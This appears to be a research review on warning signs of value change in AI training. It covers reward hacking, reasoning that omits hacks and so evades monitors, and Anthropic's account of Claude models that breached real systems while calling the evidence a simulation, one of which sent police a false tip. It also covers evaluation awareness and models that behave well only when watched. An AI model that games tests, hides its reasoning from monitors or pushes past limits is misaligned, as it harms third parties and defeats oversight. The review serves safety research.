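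The description of the task can matter as much as the hacking itself. In some runs, Jose and Stastny added a prompt saying that hacking was acceptable in this case, a technique called inoculation prompting. The models still hacked, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to. Documents that presented hacking as acceptable had the opposite effect. Models trained on them spoke favourably of hacking and then became more misaligned after learning it, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. (Golechha and colleagues got less clear results from inoculation prompts, so this protection may not be reliable.)

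### When the reasoning leaves out the hack

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can have a second model read it for signs of cheating. Golechha and colleagues found that some of their models reasoned about solving the problem honestly and then submitted a hack. In a follow-up from June 2026, UK AISI repeated the Olmo 32B experiment with three seeds and found that the penalty consistently made this mismatch more common. In Qwen 2.5 32B, the reasoning didn't match the output about 70% of the time even without the penalty, and nearly 100% of the time with it.

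The penalty can have this effect because it applies to every token, including the reasoning. A token costs the model about:

β · log(π(token) / π₀(token))

With a β of 0.02, if training has raised the probability of a word about cheating from 0.001 to 0.5, the penalty for that word is 0.02 × log(500), or about 0.12. Ordinary problem-solving words incur almost no penalty, because the starting model would have written them too. When a model has to work out the hack in writing, the reward for passing the tests outweighs the penalty. But here the same three hacks worked on nearly every problem, so the model could carry them out from memory and drop the words about cheating. A commenter tested one of the released checkpoints with its reasoning deleted entirely, and the model still hacked in all 20 attempts.

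Applying the penalty only to the final code roughly halved the mismatch. A small penalty for misleading reasoning largely removed it, though UK AISI warns that training on the reasoning could have side effects.

This could delay or prevent an alarm. If a model hacks in every attempt but mentions the hack in only 30% of them, a monitor that counts hacks from the reasoning will report a rate of 30%, below *SimHack*'s 50% threshold. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that even without such a penalty, training only on a model's outputs can make its reasoning look safer than its behaviour. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found a related problem in GPT-OSS 20B. They trained it to follow a set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations, and then trained it in some of Yudelson and Ivanov's environments. The model still learned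 to hack, and monitors caught a smaller share of its hacks than they did for a version without the rule training.

Developers should therefore measure hacking by what the model did to the environment. The reasoning may still help to show which hacking runs are dangerous, because UK AISI found misalignment rates about three times higher in models that wrote in their reasoning that they were hacking. A model trained with both the penalty and a reward for honest reasoning also had a high rate, which is evidence against the idea that the penalty caused this difference by keeping the other models close to their starting point. The difference could also arise because misalignment is easier to detect in a model that writes down what it is doing.

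### How good a precursor it is

When a model learns to hack, that is a reason to test it for wider misalignment, but a weak basis for predicting the results. In the UK team's runs with documents, with or without the prompt, models learned to hack in six combinations of model and setting. The combined score was significantly higher than in the control in four, unclear in one and lower in one. Yudelson and Ivanov found no wider change in either of their models. We can't derive a general rate from these counts, because GPT-OSS 120B appears in both studies and the training differed. Published results may also overstate the link between hacking and misalignment, since a commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post reports that several private attempts to produce misalignment this way failed and were never published.

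The evidence that hacking gives early warning of misalignment is weaker still, because no published run shows hacking beginning a measured number of steps before misalignment. A developer can still use hacking to decide when to run expensive evaluations. Running them before reinforcement learning would also be sensible, because the synthetic documents affected two of the models.

The UK team has released numbered checkpoints along with its environments, documents and evaluation code, and Yudelson and Ivanov have released their trained models and some intermediate checkpoints. Other researchers can now look for a lead time by setting one onset criterion for hacking and another for misalignment, then applying both to each run with enough saved checkpoints. They could also use these checkpoints to find out whether trait-space monitoring, so far tested only on supervised fine-tuning, works in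 reinforcement learning.

Such a test would need many more answers than a single comparison. If misalignment on one scenario rises from 5% to 10% between two checkpoints, the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points with 100 answers at each checkpoint, so the 5-point rise could easily be noise. With 500 answers at each, the standard error falls to about 1.7 points.

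## What Anthropic's training records showed after the 2026 security incidents

Anthropic had to investigate an unplanned failure in models from its own production training, whereas researchers in the reward hacking experiments had deliberately set out to produce misalignment. During cybersecurity tests, four Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems. According to their instructions, they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. The other three involved Claude Opus 4.7, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, and an internal research model.

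Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two faults in the models. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is doing. Recklessness means continuing to pursue a task even when this could cause harm.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was a simulation. When researchers showed other copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly described the evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions.

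Correcting the stated belief did little to change the behaviour. The researchers replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, adding stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the plan in about 45% of all replays, the same as before. A monitor that tracked only the model's stated beliefs would have recorded a large improvement despite the unchanged behaviour.

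### Biased reasoning across training

Anthropic then examined its models and training data, going back to the Claude 4 series, to find where the biased reasoning originated. It built 12 simulated scenarios, kept them out of training, and ran each one five times per model or checkpoint. A second model scored the reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased.

Most of the older production models averaged between 4.5 and 5.9. Mythos Preview scored about 2.4, Mythos 5 about 4, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.7 and 1.6 respectively. Anthropic concludes that its training has progressively reduced the behaviour, though Mythos 5 did clearly worse than Mythos Preview. The newest models may have had an advantage because the scenarios had already elicited biased reasoning from Mythos 5 and other production models.

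For two models, the researchers also tested checkpoints from early, midway and late in reinforcement learning. Opus 5's average fell from about 4.4 to 1.9 and then 1.7, while Mythos 5.1's fell from 1.9 to about 1.6 and stayed there. The early fall in Opus 5 is the largest change within a single run in the analysis, but three checkpoints are too few to show how sudden it was.

A separate measure used the training records. An automated classifier read samples of training episodes, each one attempt at a task, and flagged those in which the model recognized a constraint, argued its way around it and then broke it. The table compares the share of flagged episodes with the finished models' scores in the simulated scenarios.

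| Model | Early | Midway | Late | Average score when finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.6% | about 5 to 6 |
| Mythos Preview | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.1% | 2.4 |
| Mythos 5 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 4.0 |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.7% | 1.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 1.6 |

The rate did not increase during reinforcement learning in any of the five runs, and Anthropic takes this as evidence that its training tasks don't directly encourage the behaviour. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a flat average can hide a rise in one group of tasks and a fall in another, and a model could have learned the behaviour before reinforcement learning began.

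The rate of flagged episodes would also have been a poor warning sign. Late in training, Mythos 5 had the lowest rate of the five models. An alarm set at 2.3% at that stage would have caught Opus 4.6, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 but missed Mythos 5, the model behind the worst incident. Each model trained on a different mix of tasks, so these comparisons are rough, but a developer would have the same problem comparing any new model with earlier ones.

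The mismatch arose partly because the classifier mostly caught milder behaviour. In 42% of Mythos 5's flagged episodes, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check whether it had followed the rules. Only 0.5% involved the excuse from the incident, that nothing in the environment was real.

A scan for that excuse found it alongside reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour in about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes. A random sample would need about 12,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Most of the cases came from a group of computer-use tasks, some of which were faulty and couldn't be completed as intended. The model was right that the websites in these tasks were simulated. Anthropic suggests that so much practice in simulations may bias models towards assuming they are in one.

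In these tasks, the rate in Mythos 5 fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late in training. Anthropic calls the model an anomaly for how often it used the excuse, but the comparison includes no early rate for any other model. Opus 5 had a higher late rate, 0.21%, yet did much better in the simulated scenarios.

Anthropic did not find a single root cause. It suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some models push past the limits of their test environments more readily than others. Its evidence includes the finding that a version of Opus 4.8 trained to hack carried out a simulated attack in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did.

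### The version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic chose

The clearest evidence about causes comes from alignment environments, which are training tasks designed to teach a model where to stop. For example, developers can alter a coding task so that a legitimate obstacle makes it impossible, then reward the model only for accepting failure.

Anthropic had a few early environments of this kind when it trained Mythos 5, but it was unsure of their quality and had weak evidence that they made the model lazier. It trained one version with them and a second without them, and the second also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on the alignment tests available then, but within the normal variation between runs. Employees found it much more usable, so it became Mythos 5.

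Anthropic now considers leaving out the environments a mistake. In a later experiment, it returned to a checkpoint from the middle of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and continued training with a broader set of alignment environments. The average biased reasoning score was about 5.2 at that checkpoint. It fell to 4.1 in the released Mythos 5 and to 2.8 in the new branch. This is better evidence than a comparison between different models because both branches started from the same weights. However, the experiment compares only one run per branch, and the new branch used more environments than the ones Anthropic had left out, so it doesn't show exactly what keeping those would have achieved.

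The decision also shows the risk of relying on a baseline. A rule that flags only runs outside the normal range would have let this version through, as Anthropic did. Collecting more answers to the same questions might not have helped either, because the gap was small compared with the differences between ordinary runs.

A more relevant test might have helped. Anthropic later simulated a hacking exercise that had no solution within the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 12% to 39% for seven other models. The percentages depend on an automated tester that tries to provoke bad behaviour, but the gap is large. In simulated coding tasks that tempted models to escape their restricted environment, however, Mythos 5 tried to escape in 59% of runs, compared with 70% for Sonnet 4.6.

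### What a search in hindsight can find

Before the incidents, Anthropic had not closely tracked biased reasoning or measured it across training runs. It built the measures only after it knew which fault to look for. These measures show that milder forms of the fault were present in training and did not become more common. Anthropic can't tell from them whether anyone would have recognized those examples as a warning, since most involved guessing an answer or skipping a rule.

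The search also couldn't reveal signs that nobody measured. The published training analysis is based on behaviour and written reasoning. Anthropic examined activations from the incidents, but it doesn't report tracking any internal measure across checkpoints, so the case doesn't show whether such a measure would have changed earlier.

Monitors are particularly vulnerable to a model's written reasoning, because biased reasoning can persuade the monitor as well as the model. When Anthropic ran an existing offline monitor, which reviews records afterwards, on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged about 1% of the model's actions. After the researchers removed the model's reasoning from the record, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning would have hidden the internal research model's misconduct, which the monitor caught only because the model had written about the harm. Developers would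 do better to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning.

Short tests could also miss the fault. When researchers paused a copy of the record soon after Mythos 5 committed to its plan and questioned the model, it acknowledged possible real-world harm in about 88% of answers. Several hundred actions later, this had fallen almost to zero. The weights had not changed, so two evaluations of the same checkpoint could give opposite impressions depending on how long the model had been working.

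Anthropic acknowledges that its auditing before release did not warn of misalignment this severe. It had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It regards the faults as more severe forms of ones it had already described, such as an earlier model's search for users' credentials during a task, rather than a new kind of misalignment. The company found no sign that the models coordinated, tried to evade oversight or had goals beyond the exercise, so the incidents are a test of monitoring but not an example of goal consolidation.

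Finding all four incidents took several attempts. Anthropic identified three of them in July by reviewing 141,006 test runs. That search missed some transcripts, so Anthropic didn't find the fourth, the Opus 4.6 incident, until August, seven months after it happened. A wider scan covered about 481 million transcripts, and a second stage reviewed 9.2 million of them. Anthropic reports that this scan found all four incidents again and nothing else as severe.

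### METR's investigation and later findings

In its March review of Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had already written that there might be similar behaviours nobody had yet detected (METR, 2026). It recommended deeper investigation of misaligned reasoning that a model disguises. The concern was sensible but general, and METR didn't identify a particular fault or checkpoint.

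Anthropic has since agreed to let METR independently investigate the four incidents. The agreement initially covers eight weeks and gives METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants such investigations to establish which motives drove the behaviour and how training produced them. Answering those questions could be considerably more useful than searching for one fault. METR's list of updates, which runs to 5 November 2026, includes no report from the investigation.

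METR has published a separate and much narrower review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's August report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but the reviewers report that Anthropic made no redactions.

Further evidence about Mythos 5 came from a different test, which UK AISI ran in July. The model was deliberately given internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It targeted a real software project and tried unsuccessfully to get the maintainer to accept malicious code. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared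 with 0% to 13% for three other models.

One of Anthropic's more reassuring results looks less general in light of the UK institute's analysis. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 always stopped pursuing its original route when told unambiguously that the system was on the real internet, though in 22% of cases it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. But Kumari reports that in the UK test, the model kept attempting attacks after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people with no connection to the exercise. It often acknowledged that it could cause harm. A monitor designed only to catch biased reasoning could miss this kind of recklessness, because the model may admit the problem and continue anyway.

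In October, Anthropic disclosed more cases involving real websites and said that all of them had limited impact. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes one in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved murder while demonstrating how to fill in web forms. The message went to spam. The model's instructions prohibited several sensitive actions but did not mention submitting forms.

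### What laboratories check during training

Companies' safety policies typically schedule evaluations during training and before and after deployment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic's experience with biased reasoning shows that such a schedule doesn't guarantee that anyone is tracking the relevant behaviour from one checkpoint to the next.

Anthropic now uses real-time monitors that halt a training or evaluation run if the model probes the limits of its restricted environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It also checks whether its reinforcement learning tasks reward bad behaviour, and has fixed or removed many of the tasks in which Mythos 5 misbehaved. The monitors respond to misconduct itself, so at best they detect a problem as it happens. The task checks could help earlier, since a developer can repair a faulty task before the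 model has learned much from it.

Some results for intermediate checkpoints are now public, including the biased reasoning scores for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on offline monitoring during training, and lists as one limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. This is similar to the concern about abrupt value change, but a sudden difference between a smaller model and a larger one might not appear between checkpoints of either.

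OpenAI's changes in August were mainly about containment. It paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while strengthening safeguards, and tightened network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). These measures limit what a model can do if its behaviour changes, but they don't detect the change.

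METR reports that one of its employees found several new vulnerabilities in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents during three weeks of testing in early 2026. A similar three-week exercise on OpenAI's monitoring, with a colleague from Redwood Research, also found new vulnerabilities.

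## How a warning method could be validated

Anthropic searched its training records in hindsight. A developer who wants to rely on a warning method first needs to test it on runs where someone else already knows whether and when the model changed. Two studies from late 2026 did this for simpler failures, namely loops in generated text and image models losing some of what they had learned. In both, signals that looked good by ordinary standards often gave no warning.

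### A test protocol

Researchers should first define the onset of a value change using measurements that the monitor doesn't use. If the same answers determine both the alarm and the onset, the alarm can come first simply because of how the two are calculated. For example, if onset is defined as 60% of answers expressing the new value, inconsistency between answers will peak earlier, when the share reaches 50%. Using separate questions and a separate judge to define onset would prevent this.

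The onset test also needs enough questions. *What Broke & Why* puts the 95% margin of error for a score near 50% at 9.8 percentage points with 100 questions and 3.1 with 1,000. If a new goal's share of conflicts rises by two points per checkpoint, an error of 9.8 points moves the recorded onset by about five checkpoints. Recording onset too late overstates how much warning an alarm gave. The guide also reports that training scores lag a model's real ability by about 50 to 100 steps, so dating onset from those scores could overstate a monitor's lead time by up to 100 steps.

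The change must also last, and three further checkpoints may not be enough to show that. In the OLMo run that Alparslan and colleagues studied, the worrying reasoning stayed high for ten checkpoints and then fell below its starting level. In a larger model from the same family, it also fell, from 36% after fine-tuning to 22% at the end. In a validation study, researchers can wait for the run to end and count only the changes that are still present.

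Next, researchers plant changes in many runs. They should vary the step at which the harmful training begins, or a monitor could do well by raising an alarm late in every run. They also need to check that the planted change took hold. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 published models with planted behaviours against criteria set in advance, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did.

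Each run with a planted value change needs a benign control run that drifts equally far. Researchers could create one by training a copy of the starting model on harmless data until its activations have moved the same distance. Without these controls, a monitor that measures only distance could pass the test.

Researchers then fix the alarm threshold on one set of runs and test it on others. The test runs should include whole datasets and model families not used in calibration, because the trait-space monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints on new datasets but all of them on one new model. Finally, they score whether each alarm came and when.

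### Scoring alarms against the onset

De Negri and colleagues show how much the timing matters. They sampled ten answers to each of 3,630 prompts from three language models and looked for answers that fell into endless repetition. Their monitors were linear probes, simple formulas that turn a model's activations at each token into a score. They set each probe's threshold so that at most 5% of healthy answers in the calibration set would raise any alarm, then kept it fixed.

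Researchers usually score monitors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed answer gets a higher score than a healthy one. AUROC ignores when the monitor fires, so De Negri and colleagues added measures that depend on the onset, the first token of the first loop:

early-warning rate = failed answers whose first alarm came before onset / failed answers with any alarm

lead = median of (position of first alarm − position of onset)

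A negative lead is a warning. The table gives results for probes that read the model's own activations. The random alarms fire at arbitrary tokens, and De Negri and colleagues limited their false alarms in the same way.

| Model | AUROC | Failures with an alarm | Early-warning rate | Early-warning rate of random alarms | Lead in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 0.999 | 100% | 66% | 25% | −172 |
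| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.999 | 100% | 59% | 34% | −137 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.992 | 99% | 26% | 17% | +108 |

The Mistral probe has a nearly perfect AUROC and raised an alarm in 99% of failures, but about three-quarters of those alarms came after the loop had begun. A more elaborate probe, which reads a copy of the model with a trained adapter, increased the early-warning rate to at most 39%.

De Negri and colleagues also counted how many of the 256 tokens before the start of a loop each probe flagged. A probe that flagged every token would score perfectly on this count, so it needs to be compared with the share of earlier tokens flagged. On Apertus, the probe flagged 19% of the 256 tokens and 6% of earlier ones, so it was responding to something about the approaching loop. On Mistral, it flagged 3% and 5%, respectively. Information about the loop may not have been present yet.

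When De Negri and colleagues tested the Llama and Mistral probes on prompts from two held-out sources, the probes still caught almost every failure, but their early-warning rates fell to 20% and 12%. Measuring only detection would have missed this drop.

Even careful labeling can get the onset wrong. An AI judge marked where each loop began, and human reviewers then checked the failures in the test data. On Apertus, the judge had placed ten of 139 onsets between 380 and 1,250 tokens too late, so some alarms raised after a loop had begun looked like early warnings. The onset of value reorganization would be much harder to date than that of a loop, so researchers should report how the lead time changes when they move the onset.

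Medicine has had the same problem. De Negri and colleagues cite an evaluation in which a widely used sepsis monitor had an AUROC of 0.87 over all its predictions, but only 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, for predictions made before doctors had recognized the illness. The monitor may have been partly responding to the doctors' suspicions.

An alarm can also come too early to count as a warning. If a monitor fires at step 500 and the model changes at step 9,000, the two events may be unrelated. Researchers who predict epileptic seizures fix two periods in advance: a minimum interval that leaves time to act, and a window after it in which the seizure must occur. A checkpoint monitor could use the same rule, for example by requiring the change to begin between 200 and 1,500 steps after the alarm.

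### A decline that most signals missed

In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) applied a similar test across training checkpoints. The models were small encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features, and the images were simulations of a particle striking a detector. Kakati generated each image from three known numbers, two for the shape of the deposit the particle left and one for the deposit's energy. At every checkpoint, Kakati measured how accurately a linear formula could recover these numbers from the features, and called this accuracy readability.

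In nine of ten standard runs, readability rose, then fell abruptly and never returned to its peak. Kakati counted a run as declining if readability ended at least 0.07 below its peak, and placed the onset at the first checkpoint where it had fallen by at least a fifth of the total drop. If readability peaks at 0.95 and ends at 0.75, the onset is the first checkpoint after the peak at or below 0.91. The signals under test used neither labels nor these readability values, so the onset was defined independently of them. However, Kakati settled the rule after seeing most of the runs.

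The training loss kept falling throughout the decline. On eight of the eleven signals, the declining runs scored better than the stable ones at every checkpoint after onset. In every declining run, the checkpoint with the lowest loss came at or after the onset, and choosing it would have reduced readability by a median of 0.21.

Kakati then applied three standard methods for detecting changes in a series. The best combinations of signal and method raised a timely alarm in only 9 of the 26 declines that could be scored. "Timely" meant within ten epochs, or 5,000 training steps, before or after onset, so the nine may include alarms that came after the decline had begun. Kakati also picked these combinations after seeing the results from roughly 160 combinations of signal, method and threshold procedure, and the best of so many will usually do worse on new runs.

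Of the combinations that caught 9 declines, the most reliable raised a false alarm in 2 of the 13 runs without a decline, and another did so in 6 or 7.

The thresholds help to explain this. Kakati set each one at 1.1 times the highest value seen in four control runs. If a new stable run behaves like the controls, it has a one in five chance of exceeding all four, since any of the five is equally likely to be the highest. The extra 10% reduces that chance, but four runs are too few to show by how much. The controls also used images with a different distribution of shapes. One of the two threshold procedures took each run's normal level from epochs 30 to 60, when 7 of the 26 declines began.

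One measure did work by accident, when a coding mistake made a signal called LiDAR group images that shared an energy but differed in shape. With one of the threshold procedures, this version flagged 23 to 25 of the 26 declines in time and raised at most one false alarm in the 13 stable runs. It required the numbers used to generate the images, so it would be useless on ordinary data.

### False alarms over a whole run

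A low error rate at each checkpoint can still make a monitor useless. Suppose it falsely fires at 2% of checkpoints, roughly the trait-space monitor's rate on new datasets. If the errors are independent and a run has 100 checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Suppose that one run in 100 reorganizes and the monitor always catches it. In 10,000 runs, it raises an alarm in all 100 that reorganize and in about 8,590 of the other 9,900. Only about 1% of the runs with an alarm reorganize. A developer who investigated every alarm would soon stop taking them seriously.

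Errors tend to cluster within runs. Neighbouring checkpoints have nearly the same weights, so whatever causes a false alarm at one will often cause another at the next. An unlucky measurement of the starting model would also distort every later comparison with it. The average rate is 2% in each row of this table, but the consequences differ widely.

| Where the false alarms occur | Benign runs with an alarm | Alarmed runs that are real |
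|---|---|---|
| Independently, at 2% of checkpoints in every run | 87% | 1% |
| In a tenth of runs, at 20% of their checkpoints | 10% | 9% |
| In 2% of runs, at all of their checkpoints | 2% | 34% |

Researchers therefore can't calculate the rate per run from the rate per checkpoint. They have to count the benign runs that raise any alarm.

A developer could reduce false alarms by requiring two consecutive alarms before issuing a warning. If errors are independent, this would cut the share of benign runs with a warning from 87% to about 4%, but warnings would come one checkpoint later. The rule would hardly help in the table's middle row, because nearly all of the affected runs would still have two consecutive alarms.

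Counting runs shows how little evidence most studies have. The trait-space monitor raised no alarms in its 12 held-out benign runs, which sounds excellent. But if the true false alarm rate per run is p, the chance of seeing none in 12 independent runs is (1 − p)¹². Setting this equal to 0.05 gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 22%. At that rate, if one run in 100 had a real change, only about 4% of the runs that triggered an alarm would have one.

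The 22% limit may be too low, because the 12 runs came from four models with three seeds each and all used the same dataset. If the three seeds of a model always behave alike, there are only four independent cases, and the limit rises to 53%. To show that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, researchers would need 299 independent benign runs without an alarm, which is feasible with small adapters but not with the full training of a frontier model. Even at a 1% rate, half of the alarms could be false if only one run in 100 contains a real change.

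### Whether planted changes resemble natural ones

A monitor could pass all of these tests and still fail on a change that nobody planted. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between how reliably a model shows a planted behaviour and how plausibly that behaviour could have arisen in ordinary training. Training directly on examples of the behaviour is reliable, but it may leave traces that a natural change would lack, and a monitor could learn to recognize those traces instead of the change itself.

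Their own model is closer to the natural end. The behaviour they studied was following a company's rules only when monitored. They gave the model several individually harmless traits, then used reinforcement learning with a reward that did not favour this behaviour. It still grew in all three training environments. When they trained a control without the planted traits, the behaviour did not appear in two of the environments, and in the third it was weaker and seemed to have a different cause. They chose which checkpoint to study from the reward alone, so they couldn't favour one where the behaviour looked dramatic.

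This kind of planting would suit a test of early warning because researchers don't choose when the behaviour takes over, unlike when they switch datasets. However, these runs lasted only 20 steps, with an evaluation every two, which leaves little room to measure lead time. The result also failed to reproduce on one family of models, so researchers would have to check that each new model shows the change before using it. A sensible compromise might be to develop a monitor on crude planted changes and save the more natural ones for the final test.

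People find signals more easily when they know the answer, so validation should include blind exercises. One such exercise is an auditing game, in which one team plants a behaviour and another tries to find it. According to *AuditBench* (2026), three of four teams found a hidden objective in one such game. In a later game about sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability, access to the model's outputs alone was not enough.

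In the trial round of *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the auditors had 40 person-hours to examine five models, two of which were sandbagging. The round also tested the information barriers between the teams. In the final game, the benign models also had odd but harmless behaviours, which made false accusations harder to avoid. Benign runs with equal drift would serve the same purpose in testing a warning method.

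To test early warning, the planting team would have to hand over checkpoints one at a time, and the auditors would have to commit to "alarm" or "no alarm" before seeing the next one. If they saw the whole run at once, they could work backwards from the change. The test would also need more than five runs. An auditor who knew that two of five runs had changed would have a one in ten chance of guessing which two. With ten changed runs out of 20, the chance of guessing all ten would be about one in 185,000. The test is hard to repeat because auditors who have learned the answers can't take it again.

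### Models that recognize tests

All of this assumes that the test used to date onset measures how the model normally behaves. Models increasingly notice when someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post from OpenAI, gives an example from part of the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The share of alignment test answers in which the model wrote that this might be an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the training tasks didn't include alignment tests.

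A rise in test recognition from 2% to 20.6% can look like a change in values. Suppose a model puts honesty first in 60% of conflicts when it doesn't recognize a test, and in all of them when it does. The rise in recognition would increase its measured honesty from 60.8% to 68.2%, even if its ordinary behaviour hadn't changed. The rise can also hide a real change. If the model's ordinary honesty fell from 60% to 51% over the same period, its measured honesty would stay at about 61%.

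Newer evidence suggests that o3 was not an isolated case. OpenAI reports that later training runs also showed more reasoning about grading and oversight. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) gave a model with 32 billion weights the same 444 safety prompts eight times at each training checkpoint. At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of its written reasoning mentioned a possible test. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate, DPO cut it sharply, and reinforcement learning raised it again, by about half on average between steps 50 and 2,300.

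The fine-tuning data probably explains much of the early rise. Bharadwaj and Kirk compared the example answers to 6,735 prompts that appeared in both fine-tuning and DPO. About 21% of the fine-tuning answers mentioned a possible test, compared with 8% of the preferred answers in DPO. They couldn't do the same for reinforcement learning because the model's training attempts aren't public.

Counting such remarks is an unreliable way to measure awareness, though. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found an internal direction in each of six open models that partly separated test prompts from ordinary conversations. But the strength of this signal on a given prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The correlation was always below 0.19, and for most models it was no stronger than for a random direction. They also found no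 sharp fall after DPO in the 32-billion-weight OLMo model, perhaps because they used different prompts and a different judge.

The words a model uses in its reasoning can also change during training. In the o3 run, terms such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly came to mean whoever was grading the model. OpenAI's researchers discovered this only through extensive manual reading. A word list fixed at the first checkpoint would have missed more and more of this reasoning. In one test, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between late reinforcement learning and release, while misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model became better behaved or just stopped writing such thoughts down.

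Developers acknowledge the problem in their own assessments. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 that rates of evaluation awareness were "significant, and not always verbalized". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of one frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested.

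More plausible test tasks may reduce evaluation awareness, since *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness depends on how plausible the task is rather than on how realistic the scenario looks. Researchers should also measure awareness at every checkpoint, using both the written reasoning and the activations, and treat a shift in values with suspicion if awareness changed at the same time. The validation set should include some models like Mitrani Hadida and colleagues', which behave differently under monitoring, because a warning method that works only on models that behave the same with or without monitoring would miss the most important cases.

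### Rolling back to the alarm

An alarm with a long lead time and few false alarms might still be useless, because the value change could already be unavoidable when the alarm fires. Researchers can test this by returning to the checkpoint saved at the alarm, altering the training, and seeing whether the change still happens.

Researchers need a comparison, because the changed training might work equally well at any time. So they also make the same change from a randomly chosen checkpoint. A convenient choice is the step at which the alarm fired in a different run, which keeps the typical timing the same. The changed training should last equally long in both cases, perhaps 200 steps, before the original training resumes. Otherwise the run with the earlier rollback would get more of the changed training.

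From each starting point, another copy of the model should continue with the original training. Without this comparison, an intervention after a false alarm would get credit for preventing a reorganization that wasn't going to happen. The checkpoints must also include the optimizer's state (the running averages that help determine each step), because restarting without it could disturb the model.

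Suppose the results from 40 runs looked like this:

| Starting point | Reorganized under the original training | Reorganized after 200 steps of changed training |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint at the alarm | 80% | 30% |
| Random checkpoint | 80% | 60% |

Intervening at the alarm cut the share of runs that reorganized by 50 percentage points, compared with 20 points for intervening at a random time, so the alarm identified a good moment to act. With 40 runs in each group, the 30-point gap in the last column has a standard error of about 11 points. With ten runs in each, the standard error would be 21 points, and the same gap could easily be chance. If the two reductions had been equal, the changed training might still be worth using, but the developer could apply it on a schedule and ignore the alarm. If the intervention had not helped at either time, the reorganization might already have been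 unavoidable, or the researchers might have chosen the wrong intervention.

Parts of this test have already been tried. Anthropic rolled Mythos 5 back to a checkpoint from the middle of its training, but did not use an alarm to choose the checkpoint. Kakati prevented the encoders' decline by letting the shape differ slightly between the two images in each training pair. None of the modified runs declined, while nine of ten standard runs did. The change was in place from the start of training, so the result doesn't show whether making it after an alarm would work.

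Researchers could test this on the encoders first, since a standard run takes only three to seven hours on one graphics processor. They could use the accidental version of LiDAR as the alarm, because it is already known to flag most of the declines near their onset. If rolling back at those alarms did no better than rolling back at random, they would have reason to doubt either the intervention or the rollback test before spending money on a language model.
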